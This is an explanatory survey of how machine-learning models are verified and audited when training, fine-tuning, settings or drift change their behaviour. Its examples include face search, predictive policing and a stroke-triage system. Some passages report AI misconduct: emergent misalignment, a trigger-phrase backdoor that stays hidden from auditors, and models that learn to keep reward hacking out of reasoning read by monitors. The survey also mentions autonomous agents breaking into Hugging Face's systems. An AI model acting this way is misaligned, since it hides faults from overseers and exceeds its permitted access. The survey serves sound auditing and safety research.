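# Verifying and auditing machine-learning models that change during training and updating

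## What verification and auditing establish, and how a learned model changes

Verification and auditing check whether a machine-learning system behaves as its makers, buyers or regulators believe it does. Verification means showing, by proof or systematic testing, that a system has a precisely stated property. In an audit, someone who can report independently of the system's maker and user assesses the system against a stated standard. Either way, the result describes the system as it was when examined. Developers then keep training the model, operators change its settings, and the company that hosts it may substitute a different model under the same name. The result may then no longer be true, and often nobody can tell without examining the system again. This uncertainty matters in police face search, where a false match can send officers to the wrong person.

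### Weights in place of instructions

A programmer who writes a payroll program puts its rules into the code, where another programmer can read them. A learned model has code too, but the code mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and what the model does depends on which numbers. Most current AI uses neural networks, in which layers of simple units pass signals to one another through connections, and each connection has a strength, called its weight. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, when a model makes mistakes during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance.

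Write f(x; w) for the model's output on input x when its weights are w. Given n examples, each an input xᵢ with a desired answer yᵢ, training searches for weights that make the average error small:

average error(w) = (1/n) × Σ error(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

The developer chooses the examples, the measure of error and the shape of the network, but nobody chooses what f does with an input outside the examples. That depends on the w on which the search ended, and many values of w can give nearly the same average error while treating a new input differently. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), a collection of technical notes on self-driving cars, similarly says that the design of such a system determines how it learns but not what it will learn.

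A checker therefore has no obvious specification to check a learned model against. Ordinary programs often have natural requirements. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) gives the examples of termination (the program eventually stops) and freedom from deadlock (its parts never wait on each other forever). Recognizing a pedestrian is harder to specify. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) raises this problem for ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, which assumes that engineers can completely specify a component's safety requirements. They can't do this for recognizing pedestrians, which is why they train a model from examples. The examples can't replace a specification, because a model can fit them by picking up details peculiar to the training set, and checking it against the same examples only confirms that training worked.

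AI companies now publish long documents, called model specs, that state in ordinary language how their chatbots should behave. These documents contain conflicts. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) split OpenAI's Model Spec into 405 rules and had a language model look for rules that no single reply could satisfy together. It found 13 candidate conflicts, and the researchers confirmed five by hand. One arises when a user wants only comments added to a broken program, because one rule is that the chatbot should not change text the user did not ask it to change, and another is that code should run.

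Five conflicts among 405 rules is not many. Checkers face a worse problem because the document and the deployed models change on separate schedules, and outsiders do not know which version shaped which model. The documents are still useful for deciding what to test. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) put more than 300,000 dilemmas to twelve models. Violations of the spec were 5 to 13 times as frequent in the dilemmas on which the models disagreed most.

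### Proofs, tests and audits

Engineers work around the missing specification by specifying less. *Verification of the learned model*, by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, sets out a procedure in which engineers turn a requirement into test cases, mathematical properties or both. A test feeds the model chosen inputs and compares the outputs with expected ones. Formal verification either proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in a stated range or finds a counterexample. A typical property is that no small change in the brightness of a given photograph alters the model's answer. The property must also be relevant to the conditions in which the system will work. For a self-driving car, Ashmore and colleagues point out, steadiness under changes of weather matters more than steadiness under changes of image contrast.

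Proofs, tests and audits differ in the claim they support, the object it covers, the evidence behind it, and whether it matters who does the work. A proof supports a claim about every input in a specified range, for one exact set of weights. Anyone with the weights and the right software can recheck it, so it hardly matters who produced it. Proofs are also hard to produce. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline from the US standards institute, says that formal verification of large models "is not generally achievable".

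A test supports a claim about a rate on inputs like those the testers sampled. It tests a configuration, which is a model version together with its threshold, reference database, preprocessing and other settings. The threshold is the score above which a system reports a match or a positive decision, and it can matter as much as the software. In *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the program that searches the Police National Database with still images, known as retrospective face recognition. With no threshold, 3,510 of 3,513 searches for people in the test database put the right person first. With the same program and photographs, a threshold of 0.9 reduced the success rate to 91.9%.

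An audit supports a claim that something meets a standard, and its subject can be much broader than a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside auditors examine the activities, records, technologies and claims of the leading AI companies. Proofs and tests may serve as evidence, alongside documents and interviews. A company that tests its own model, however carefully, has not had an audit, because an audit must be done by outsiders. An outside test of software is also not an audit of everything around it. The National Physical Laboratory's test for the Home Office examined only the algorithm's results, not whether officers who review the matches correct its errors or add to them.

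The vocabulary is unsettled. NIST separates verification, which checks whether a system meets the specification its builders worked to, from validation, which checks whether it suits the intended use. A system can pass one and fail the other. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), published in August, still invited comments on how to define these words, and the institute's planned standard on the subject was still a draft outline at the end of July. The word "verified" in a supplier's contract is therefore unclear unless the supplier specifies which property was verified, in which version, and at what settings.

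### What an examiner can reach

Black-box access lets an auditor only submit inputs and see outputs, while white-box access lets them examine a model's weights and internal activity. Writers call access between the two "grey-box", but they define it differently, so a promise of grey-box access can mean quite different things. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses the term for a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities a model computes before it settles on an answer. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to the logs, prompts and settings of a deployed system, without the weights.

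The model's owner normally has white-box access, and a business that deploys someone else's model has the logs. An outside regulator typically starts with black-box access, and *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* notes that deeper access requires the cooperation of whoever holds the model. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) finds the same division between internal teams and external researchers, and adds that competition is making companies more secretive. Access may remain limited even after a serious incident. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven pre-agreed questions, and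 could not query the main model involved.

How much limited access hinders an audit depends on what the auditor is checking. Goyal and colleagues trained small networks to act as auditors and varied their access to the model's internals, their number of queries and their size. For estimating the gap between two groups in a classifier's average prediction, queries and computing power mattered more than access. For catching a developer who passes off the model's response to one input as its response to another, access was decisive. The classifiers in both experiments were small, so these trade-offs may not carry over to commercial systems. Still, a regulator without the weights may be able to measure a group gap with enough queries. Rare behaviour is harder to detect this way, because no practical number of queries covers everything a user might submit. *Expanding External Access To Frontier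 AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* describes black-box methods as unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off.

### Ways a system changes

An update is any change to what a deployed system does, whether it comes from changes to the weights, data, software or settings, or from a different model being served under the same name. Models also change before deployment. Training produces a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at successive moments, and testing one checkpoint does not test the next. After release, a developer may retrain the model on newer data, either on a schedule or when performance drops. Fine-tuning continues training from finished weights on a smaller set of examples, usually to fit the model to a particular task or style of behaviour.

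A system may also learn while people use it, though this is rarer than the phrase "learning system" suggests. Brecker, Lins and colleagues (2025), in *AI Impermanence*, interviewed 26 specialists, who reported that most systems could not learn continuously: people fed in new data by hand, and many organizations avoided retraining altogether for fear of unwanted changes. Those interviews date from 2022, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes today's chatbots in much the same way. Developers train the model, freeze the weights, evaluate and deploy. When a chatbot recalls a user's name from an earlier conversation, it is looking the name up, and its weights stay as they were. (Its behaviour has changed all the same, so an auditor needs to know what it can look up.)

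Some companies now leave little time between freezes. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant called Composer, collects users' reactions to the current version, converts them into a training signal, adjusts all the weights, runs its tests and releases the result. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the whole cycle takes about five hours. Composer is still frozen between releases, but at that pace a week-long audit could span more than thirty versions.

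Other changes involve no training. An operator can change a threshold or add faces to a database in minutes, and each added face creates another chance of a false match. In its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the National Physical Laboratory examined software that compares passers-by with a watchlist. For people not on the list, it estimated a false-alert rate of about 1 in 5,700 with 18,000 faces on the watchlist and 1 in 57,000 with 1,800. The laboratory ran its test with 180,000 faces and scaled the results down, using the rule that false alerts rise in proportion to the size of the list as long as they are rare. The tenfold difference therefore comes from this rule rather than from two separate trials.

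Finally, a customer who uses a model over the internet may know it only by name. The provider can change how it serves the same model, which is version drift, or replace or withdraw the model itself, which is product drift. An audit's temporal validity, the period during which its result still describes the system in use, then depends on the provider's release schedule. Laws alone do not settle whether an audit still applies, since they must first define which changes count as a modification.

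A result can also go out of date even if nobody has changed the system. Brecker and colleagues recount that in March 2020, the grocery service Instacart had a model for suggesting replacements for out-of-stock products, and its accuracy fell from 93% to 61% because the pandemic had changed how people shopped.

### A thousand face searches

An invented example shows how much a single setting can affect the results. Police run 1,000 searches, each with a photograph of a different person. Of these people, 200 are in the reference database ("listed") and 800 are not. Half of each set belong to group A and half to group B. The software scores the photograph's similarity to every face in the database and returns the best match if its score exceeds the threshold. For simplicity, a search for a listed person returns either the right person or nobody.

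A true-positive rate is the share of real positives that a system finds, and a false-positive rate is the share of real negatives that it wrongly flags. In face search, the true-positive identification rate is the share of listed people whom the software correctly finds, and the false-positive identification rate is the share of searches for unlisted people that wrongly return someone. A group gap is the difference in one of these rates between two groups.

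| | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Listed people found, of 200 | 190 (95%) | 172 (86%) |
| Group A, of 100 | 96 (96%) | 90 (90%) |
| Group B, of 100 | 94 (94%) | 82 (82%) |
| Group gap in true-positive rate | 2 points | 8 points |
| Unlisted people wrongly matched, of 800 | 40 (5%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Group A, of 400 | 8 (2%) | 1 (0.25%) |
| Group B, of 400 | 32 (8%) | 3 (0.75%) |
| Group gap in false-positive rate | 6 points | 0.5 points |
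| Searches that return a match, group A, of 500 | 104 (20.8%) | 91 (18.2%) |
| Searches that return a match, group B, of 500 | 126 (25.2%) | 85 (17.0%) |
| Share of all matches that are wrong | 40 of 230 (17%) | 4 of 176 (2%) |

The model's weights are the same in both columns. Raising the threshold can only remove matches, so the software makes fewer false matches but misses more of the people the police are looking for. The gap between the groups in false matches nearly closes, while the gap in missed people grows fourfold. The false-match gap shrinks partly because both groups' rates fall, and group B's is still three times group A's, down from four times. Group A now has one false match and group B has three, too few to read much into the ratio.

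Some auditors instead measure statistical parity, meaning that groups receive positive decisions at equal rates. By that measure, the difference reverses between thresholds, with group B receiving more matches at 0.80 and group A receiving more at 0.90. An auditor who reported any of these figures without the threshold would have told the police very little. The size of the database matters too, because by the laboratory's rule of proportion, a database ten times as large would raise the false matches at the higher threshold from 4 back to about 40.

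Retraining can change every weight at once, and no one can read off its effects from a table like this. Why do updates undo assurance even when the developer meant to change something else? What assurance can proof, outside testing and examination of the internals each restore after a change? And can a state verify and audit the systems its own police use, when the supplier usually holds the weights and the police control the settings?

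## Why training and updating change behaviour nobody meant to change

Developers usually retrain a model to fix a specific problem, such as its failure to detect a certain kind of pedestrian. Other behaviour changes as well, for several unrelated reasons. Retraining changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks. Many different models get the same test score, and retraining may produce a different one. A misdirected penalty can teach a model to hide a fault, and a system retrained on data that its own decisions produced can drift even if nobody changes its design.

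### Weights that serve every task

A training algorithm works out each step from the examples in front of it, then applies the step to weights that the model uses for everything else. A short formula gives the side effect. Let g(x) be the list of sensitivities of the output on x, one number per weight, each showing how much the output moves when that weight rises slightly. After one small step on example A, using squared error, the output on a different example B moves as follows:

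change in output on B ≈ step size × (desired − actual output on A) × (g(A) · g(B))

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. Example B is unaffected only if no weight matters to both examples or the effects happen to cancel.

Suppose a model has two weights, both equal to 1, and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. On B = (1, 0) it gives 1, which is correct. On A = (1, 1) it gives 2, but the right answer is 3. A training step of size 0.5 on A raises both weights to 1.5. The model now gets A right, but its answer on B has gone from 1 to 1.5. Weights of 1 and 2 would have been right on both, but the step was computed from A alone, so it could not take B into account.

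A neural network's loss of old skills during new training is called catastrophic forgetting. McCloskey and Cohen described it in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1989). They taught a small network the addition problems involving the number one, then the problems involving two. Within a few rounds of training on the second set, the network got most of the first set wrong. To prevent this, developers commonly mix old examples into the new training or penalize changes to the weights that mattered most to the old task, as Kirkpatrick and colleagues did in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2017). Both remedies protect only the behaviour that someone thought to preserve, so the organizations that told Brecker and colleagues they avoided retraining had reason to fear it.

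Fine-tuning can also produce bad behaviour that the model did not show before. *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the best-known case, which Betley and colleagues found by accident, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, some of its answers told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, or argued for wiping out humanity. "Misalignment" means behaviour that goes against what developers and users want, and "emergent" refers to its spread beyond the training topic.

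The rate depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original figures as 20% of answers on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 fixed in advance. The most informative part of the experiment was a control in which Betley and colleagues trained another copy on the same insecure code, but with requests that presented it as material for a security course. The broad effect largely disappeared, so the insecure code can't have been the whole cause. What the surrounding text implied about the person writing the code seems to have mattered too. Betley and colleagues also trained a version to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared in the request. It gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and looked normal otherwise, so an auditor who did not know the phrase would probably have passed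 it.

Nadaf looked for the start of the effect in the first training step of an open model with 14 billion weights. For 75 groups of questions unrelated to code, Nadaf calculated how far that step would shift the model's preference from a prewritten aligned answer towards a misaligned one. In 69% of the groups, insecure code caused a larger shift than the identical code labelled as educational. But the difference was only about 7% of the shift common to both, and a step on ordinary, harmless chat caused a slightly larger shift than either. A random change to the weights had almost no effect. Training on any real text seems to change the answers to unrelated questions a little, as expected from the formula above.

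Nadaf's model did not reproduce the original contrast in its actual answers, and if anything the order was reversed. After 375 steps, a second language model judged 1.8 to 5.2% of the insecure-code versions' answers to be misaligned, compared with 4.5 to 8.0% for the educational versions.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained the same open model on harmful financial advice, then sound advice, then harmful advice again. At first, as few as 40 sound examples seemed to remove the harmful behaviour, and it did not return during the second round of harmful training. The researchers then noticed that the sound answers in their data were much longer than the harmful ones. When they made the lengths similar, the second round made the model harmful again. A developer who had stopped at the first result would have reported a lasting repair without knowing that it depended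 on the length of the training answers.

The largest comparison so far appeared in November 2026. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause the effect, which gave them 104 altered models. They tested eight kinds of bad behaviour with 3,202 questions and left out any question on the topic of the training data. Their score is the increase in a behaviour as a share of the room left for it to increase:

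shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A model that deceives in 20% of cases before training and 60% after scores 0.5, because its rate rose by 0.4 out of a possible 0.8. Averaged over behaviours and datasets, scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, and model size did not predict the order. For most of the datasets, the researchers also trained models on the same prompts with good answers, and these controls hardly changed.

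Ministral, at the high end of that range, also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of ordinary ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect lost ability. Qwen3.8's near-zero score may be due to its architecture, because the fine-tuning method changed attention, the mechanism that relates words to one another, in only 16 of its 64 layers. Domingues and colleagues also trained each combination only once, so nobody knows how much the figures would vary on a second run.

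For an auditor, the study's most useful finding is that the short test used in most earlier studies tracks the overall amount of misalignment fairly well but is a poor guide to which behaviours changed. This matters because an auditor usually has a particular behaviour in mind. The eight models trained on insecure code averaged 0.00 on the short test's eight questions, yet discrimination rose by 0.18 on the longer test. Among pairs of altered models with identical scores on the short test, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

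A developer may be able to predict some of this damage. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded a model's internal signals in response to test questions before fine-tuning and used them to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. The method covers only the questions that someone has already chosen to test.

### Equal scores, different models

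If a developer retrains a model with the same data and program but a different random seed, the new model has different weights but the same test score. The seed is the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that score alike on the standard test but behave differently elsewhere. In one of the paper's examples, networks that graded photographs of the retina for signs of diabetic eye disease differed only in their seed. They did equally well on ordinary test images, but their accuracy diverged on images from a type of camera absent from the training data, so a hospital with that camera could not use the standard test to choose between them.

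This freedom has limits. Zhang and colleagues varied the schedule of a narrow fine-tuning run to find a model that learned the task equally well without becoming broadly misaligned, but they found no strong example. Such models may be rare, or ordinary training may seldom reach them.

Two models with the same score can give different answers even on the test set. Say an old and a new yes-or-no classifier are each 95% accurate on the same 10,000 cases, so each gets 500 wrong. With only two possible answers, they disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. If s is the number of cases that both get wrong, the old model alone is wrong on 500 − s cases and the new model alone on another 500 − s, so they disagree on 1,000 − 2s cases.

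| Cases both get wrong | Cases on which they disagree | Old right, new wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 500 (identical errors) | 0 | 0 |
| 250 | 500 (5%) | 250 |
| 25 (errors independent) | 950 (9.5%) | 475 |
| 0 (no errors in common) | 1,000 (10%) | 500 |

The last column counts negative flips, the cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Real models tend to get the same hard cases wrong, so the bottom rows are extremes. But a report that accuracy stayed at 95% is consistent with every row.

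A better score does not rule out negative flips either. Negative flips minus positive flips (old wrong, new right) equals the change in total errors, and the accuracy figures show only that difference. On 10,000 test cases, a new model that is 96% accurate makes 400 errors, and all of them could be on cases its 95% accurate predecessor got right.

People notice these errors more than the average suggests. People who work with a model learn when to trust it and when to check its answers. If an update breaks cases they had learned to trust, the person and the model together can do worse, even though the model alone has improved. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied this problem in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019) and proposed scoring updates for compatibility, the share of the old model's correct answers that the new one still gets right. In the table's bottom row, compatibility is 9,000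 out of 9,500, or 95%.

Developers can train a new model to be compatible with the old one. Yan and colleagues, in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021), reduced negative flips in image classifiers by making the new model imitate the old one more closely on the examples that the old one got right. This can sacrifice some of the improvement that motivated the update, since imitating the old model also preserves some of its other behaviour.

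### A penalty that hides the evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this text, or have another model read it, for signs of cheating. A common form is reward hacking, which means earning the training reward by a shortcut, such as editing the tests that a program is supposed to pass. It arises in reinforcement learning, where the model attempts a task, a scoring program grades the attempt, and the algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

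Penalizing any mention of a shortcut in a model's reasoning can train the model to take shortcuts without mentioning them. Suppose that passing the tests earns 1 point, an honest attempt passes 40% of the time, and a shortcut always passes. If the scoring program deducts 0.7 points when the reasoning mentions a shortcut, an honest attempt earns 0.4 points on average and an openly discussed shortcut earns 0.3, so training favours the honest attempt. But a shortcut that the reasoning never mentions earns the full point. If the model produces a few such attempts by chance, training will make them more common.

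Google estimated the effect of training pressure on a model's written reasoning by analysing an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. The results appear in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Over the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of the model's shortcuts that were left out of the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

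These percentages measure different things. If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were about 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80. Words about hacking therefore declined much faster than openly discussed shortcuts did. A monitor that searched the reasoning for those words would have recorded a large improvement while the number of shortcuts grew by about a quarter.

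In Google's comparison run, the reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring process, and mentions of hacking stayed about level. This is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the silence about hacking in the other run, though it comes from only one pair of runs.

OpenAI researchers had earlier tried such training in an experiment. *CoT Monitoring* (CoT stands for "chain of thought", another name for written reasoning) showed that GPT-4o could catch reward hacking by reading a stronger model's reasoning. The researchers then made GPT-4o's verdict part of the reward. Light training produced more capable and better-behaved models, which would have given a developer reason to continue. With heavier training, the models learned to keep their intentions out of the text, a result that led the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz to call the practice *The Most Forbidden Technique*.

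Reasoning can also become less informative for reasons nobody has identified. TNW (2026) reported that the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when the model tried to evade oversight. OpenAI called this an open research priority. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to calculate which training pressures make a trait more common, so that such changes can be measured rather than guessed at. For now, an auditor who relies on written reasoning should ask whether any part of the reward depended on it, because the auditor cannot tell from the finished text.

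### Data that the system helped to produce

A model can also go wrong when each retraining works as planned. Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will occur, police patrol those places, and the crimes they record go into the next forecast. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues modelled this loop as draws of coloured balls from an urn.

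A city has two neighbourhoods, A and B, and one patrol. An urn starts with red balls for A and black balls for B, in proportion to past recorded crime. Each morning the police draw a ball, put it back, and patrol the neighbourhood of that colour. If the patrol finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. If p is the share of red balls, and a and b are the chances that a patrol finds a crime in A and in B, then on any day the chance of adding a red ball is p × a, and the chance of adding a black one is (1 − p) × b.

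Suppose first that the neighbourhoods are equally prone to crime, so a = b, but past policing has left 60 red balls and 40 black. The patrol visits A on 60% of days and finds 60% of its crimes there. On average the share of red balls stays the same, but chance moves it up or down, mostly in the early days, when each new ball changes the share more. The share eventually settles at a value that depends on the starting balls and early luck, with no tendency to return to 50%. An analyst who checked the forecast against the new records would find close agreement throughout.

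If A has more crime, the urn exaggerates the difference. Each colour grows in proportion to the balls it already has and to its neighbourhood's crime rate. Leaving chance aside, the growth of the two colours obeys this rule:

growth factor of black = (growth factor of red)^(b/a)

Suppose A has twice B's crime rate and there are 50 balls of each colour at the start. When the red balls have multiplied by 100, to 5,000, the black ones have multiplied by the square root of 100, to 500. The patrol now goes to A on 91% of days, although A has only 67% of the crime. Ensign and colleagues proved that A's share of patrols approaches 100% in the long run. It rises more slowly when the crime rates are closer. With rates of 11% and 10%, the same hundredfold growth in red balls leaves A with 60% of the patrols, although it has 52% of the crime.

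To correct this, they propose that when the patrol finds a crime, the police add the ball only with a probability equal to the other colour's current share. A crime found in a heavily patrolled area therefore counts for less. The chance of adding red becomes p × a × (1 − p), and that of adding black becomes (1 − p) × b × p. Both contain the factor p × (1 − p), so new balls arrive in the ratio a to b whatever the urn contains, and in the example the share settles at 67%.

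Real departments would find this correction hard to apply, because it requires a known, nonzero chance of patrolling each area. Software that always sends officers to the top-ranked areas gives the others no chance of a patrol. The correction also assumes that a patrol is equally likely to notice a given offence in either neighbourhood. Many departments give their software crimes that residents report as well as those that officers discover. Ensign and colleagues found that residents' reports weaken the feedback loop but do not remove it.

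Lum and Isaac had tested the idea on a real city in *To Predict and Serve?* (2016). They ran the published algorithm behind PredPol, then a leading commercial product, on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. They also estimated where drug use occurred by combining a national health survey with census data. Estimated use was spread fairly evenly over the city, but recorded drug crime was concentrated in a few poorer, mostly non-white areas. The algorithm would have sent police back to those areas, targeting Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in both groups. When Lum and Isaac assumed that each extra patrol led police to record 20% more crime, the algorithm's crime forecasts for the targeted areas rose further.

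This was a simulation. Oakland was not using the product, and PredPol said it did not forecast drug crime, the kind of offence whose records depend most on where officers look. Evidence from actual use is mixed. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler, 2018) examined a trial in Los Angeles that randomly assigned either the software or human analysts to choose the day's patrol areas. The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between the two. Two of the three researchers were founders of PredPol, but the random assignment makes the comparison a strong one. Its scope is narrow, though, because the analysts also worked from recorded crime, so both sets of maps could have had the same bias.

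Sankin, Mehrotra and colleagues, reporters for The Markup and Gizmodo, obtained more than five million of the company's predictions. In *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), they reported that the places with the fewest predictions tended to be whiter and richer. Either a feedback loop or real differences in crime could produce that pattern. In *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023), Sankin and Mattu checked 23,631 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey. Fewer than 100 matched a crime of the predicted type that police later recorded, a success rate below half a percent. A low rate was to be expected because the predictions covered small areas and short periods. A fair assessment would compare it with the success rate of a simpler method, such as sending patrols wherever crime was highest last month.

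All these checks rely on recorded crime, which is a poor standard for an audit. The number of recorded crimes equals the number of crimes multiplied by the chance that each one is recorded. Suppose two areas each have 100 offences, and police record 30% of them in one and 15% in the other. A model that predicts twice as much crime in the first area will look perfectly calibrated. An audit against the same records will wrongly confirm the prediction, and collecting more of them will only make the auditor more confident in it.

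The damage depends on the offence. Owners report most stolen cars because insurers require it, while drug possession rarely comes to light unless an officer searches someone. Restricting the data to victims' reports helps only partly. *The Effect of Differential Victim Crime Reporting on Predictive Policing Systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) showed this in a simulation based on Bogotá, where residents of some districts reported crime less often and the forecasts moved patrols away from those districts. An auditor needs a measure that does not rely on police data, such as a survey that asks people whether they have been victims. Such surveys are usually too small to give reliable figures for single neighbourhoods, the level at which the software makes forecasts.

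### The same input, a different answer

A user of an updated system sees none of these causes. The doctor or officer enters the same facts as last month and gets a different recommendation. Hatherley coined the term "update opacity" for cases where even experts cannot explain why, and *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) develops the idea. It differs from the familiar complaint that a model is a black box because it concerns the difference between two versions. A person might understand both versions fairly well and still be unable to say what changed.

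Their main example is a system that advises emergency doctors whether to treat a stroke patient on the spot, transfer them to a specialist centre or keep them under observation. New software in the hospitals' scanners alters the images slightly, so the provider retrains the model on recent cases. Overall accuracy improves a little, and the system stays within the limits it met at its original assessment. But it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients with moderate symptoms. Four days later, a doctor who doesn't know about the update keeps a patient under observation who should have been transferred. The provider can show that the system met its standard, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the system arrived, but neither can show that the doctor could have known about the change.

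Would an explanation method have helped? A common kind divides a model's score among the inputs, so that the contributions add up to the difference between this patient's score and the model's average score. Suppose that both versions average 0.30 and recommend transfer above 0.50, and that one patient's results are as follows:

| | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
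| Age | +0.02 | +0.08 | +0.06 |
| Scan | +0.10 | +0.14 | +0.04 |
| Symptoms | +0.04 | +0.03 | −0.01 |
| Patient's score | 0.46 | 0.55 | +0.09 |

Subtracting one explanation from the other shows the doctor that age now counts for more in this case and accounts for most of the change. This is only part of an answer, because Hatherley's definition concerns why the versions differ in general, and a single patient can't show that. The table also doesn't show why age gained influence. The cause might be the mix of recent patients or just a different random seed, and a doctor couldn't use the second explanation even if it were true. Different explanation methods may also divide the same score differently among the inputs.

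The method fails when only the threshold has changed. If the provider leaves the model alone and lowers the threshold from 0.50 to 0.45, the patient who scored 0.46 is transferred instead of observed. But the explanations of the score before and after the change are identical, so subtracting one from the other gives zero in every row. The same thing happens when police change the threshold on a face-search system.

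Ferrario and Hatherley object more broadly that research on explanations has mostly considered how updates make explanations outdated. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that £2,000 more income would have secured the loan, then retrain the model so that this is no longer true. Explaining the update itself is a separate task, and they doubt that users could absorb an explanation of every update. If a provider announced every change, the few that matter would be hard to notice.

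They propose a rule for choosing. The provider measures the system on several dimensions, such as accuracy, stability and performance in particular groups, and records the results at deployment as a list m(t₀). After each update it measures again, and it must tell users if the distance from the original list exceeds a limit ε:

disclose if Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε

They suggest calculating Δ by adding up the absolute differences. Comparing with the original list, instead of the previous version, prevents many small updates from adding up to a large change without anyone being notified. For the stroke system, the notice might be a line on the doctor's screen about transfers of patients over 75, which the doctor could tap for details, with a full record for auditors.

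What the rule requires depends on which measures are in the list. Take the two classifiers that are each 95% accurate and disagree on 10% of cases. If the list contains only accuracy, the distance between them is zero, and the provider has nothing to disclose. Adding the share of cases on which the updated system still gives its original answer would raise the distance to 0.10. The choice of baseline is also a problem, because a doctor who joined the hospital last month learned the behaviour of a later version than the one at t₀. Ferrario and Hatherley leave the measures and the limit to be settled case by case, so a provider that chose them by itself could decide how much it had to disclose. To count changed answers, someone has to run the same patients' data through both versions, which is possible only if the provider has kept the old one in working order, with its threshold and other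 settings.

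## Proofs about a network's behaviour, its identity and its training

Running the same cases through two versions of a model shows only how they differ on those cases. A formal proof also covers untested inputs, but relying on it after an update requires formal verification to check that the property still holds for the new weights, and cryptography to check that the weights in use are the ones in the proof.

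### Proving a bound for every input

A formal property consists of a region of inputs and a condition that the output must meet everywhere in it. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. It has two hidden units that use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers alone:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − h₂

Bound propagation can prove that y never exceeds 1.2 in the region, which testing can't do because the region contains infinitely many inputs. It computes the range of values each layer can take from the range of the layer before it. The value of x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1. The value of h₂ also lies between 0 and 1. The output is therefore at most the largest h₁ minus the smallest h₂, or 1 − 0 = 1. This is below 1.2, so the property holds for every input in the region.

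Suppose retraining raises the weight on h₁ from 1 to 1.3, so that y = 1.3h₁ − h₂. The same calculation now gives an upper bound of 1.3. This doesn't refute the property, because the true maximum may be lower, so the verifier searches for an input that violates it. At the input (1, 0), h₁ is 1, h₂ is 0 and y is 1.3, so the property fails. The old proof is still correct, but it applies only to the old weights.

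A tester could easily have missed this. Only about 0.23% of the input region gives an output above 1.2, so 100 inputs drawn uniformly at random would have a 79% chance of all passing. The property holds for any positive weight on h₁ up to 1.2, because the largest possible output equals that weight. In a real network, thousands or millions of weights change together, and the safe margin is much harder to calculate.

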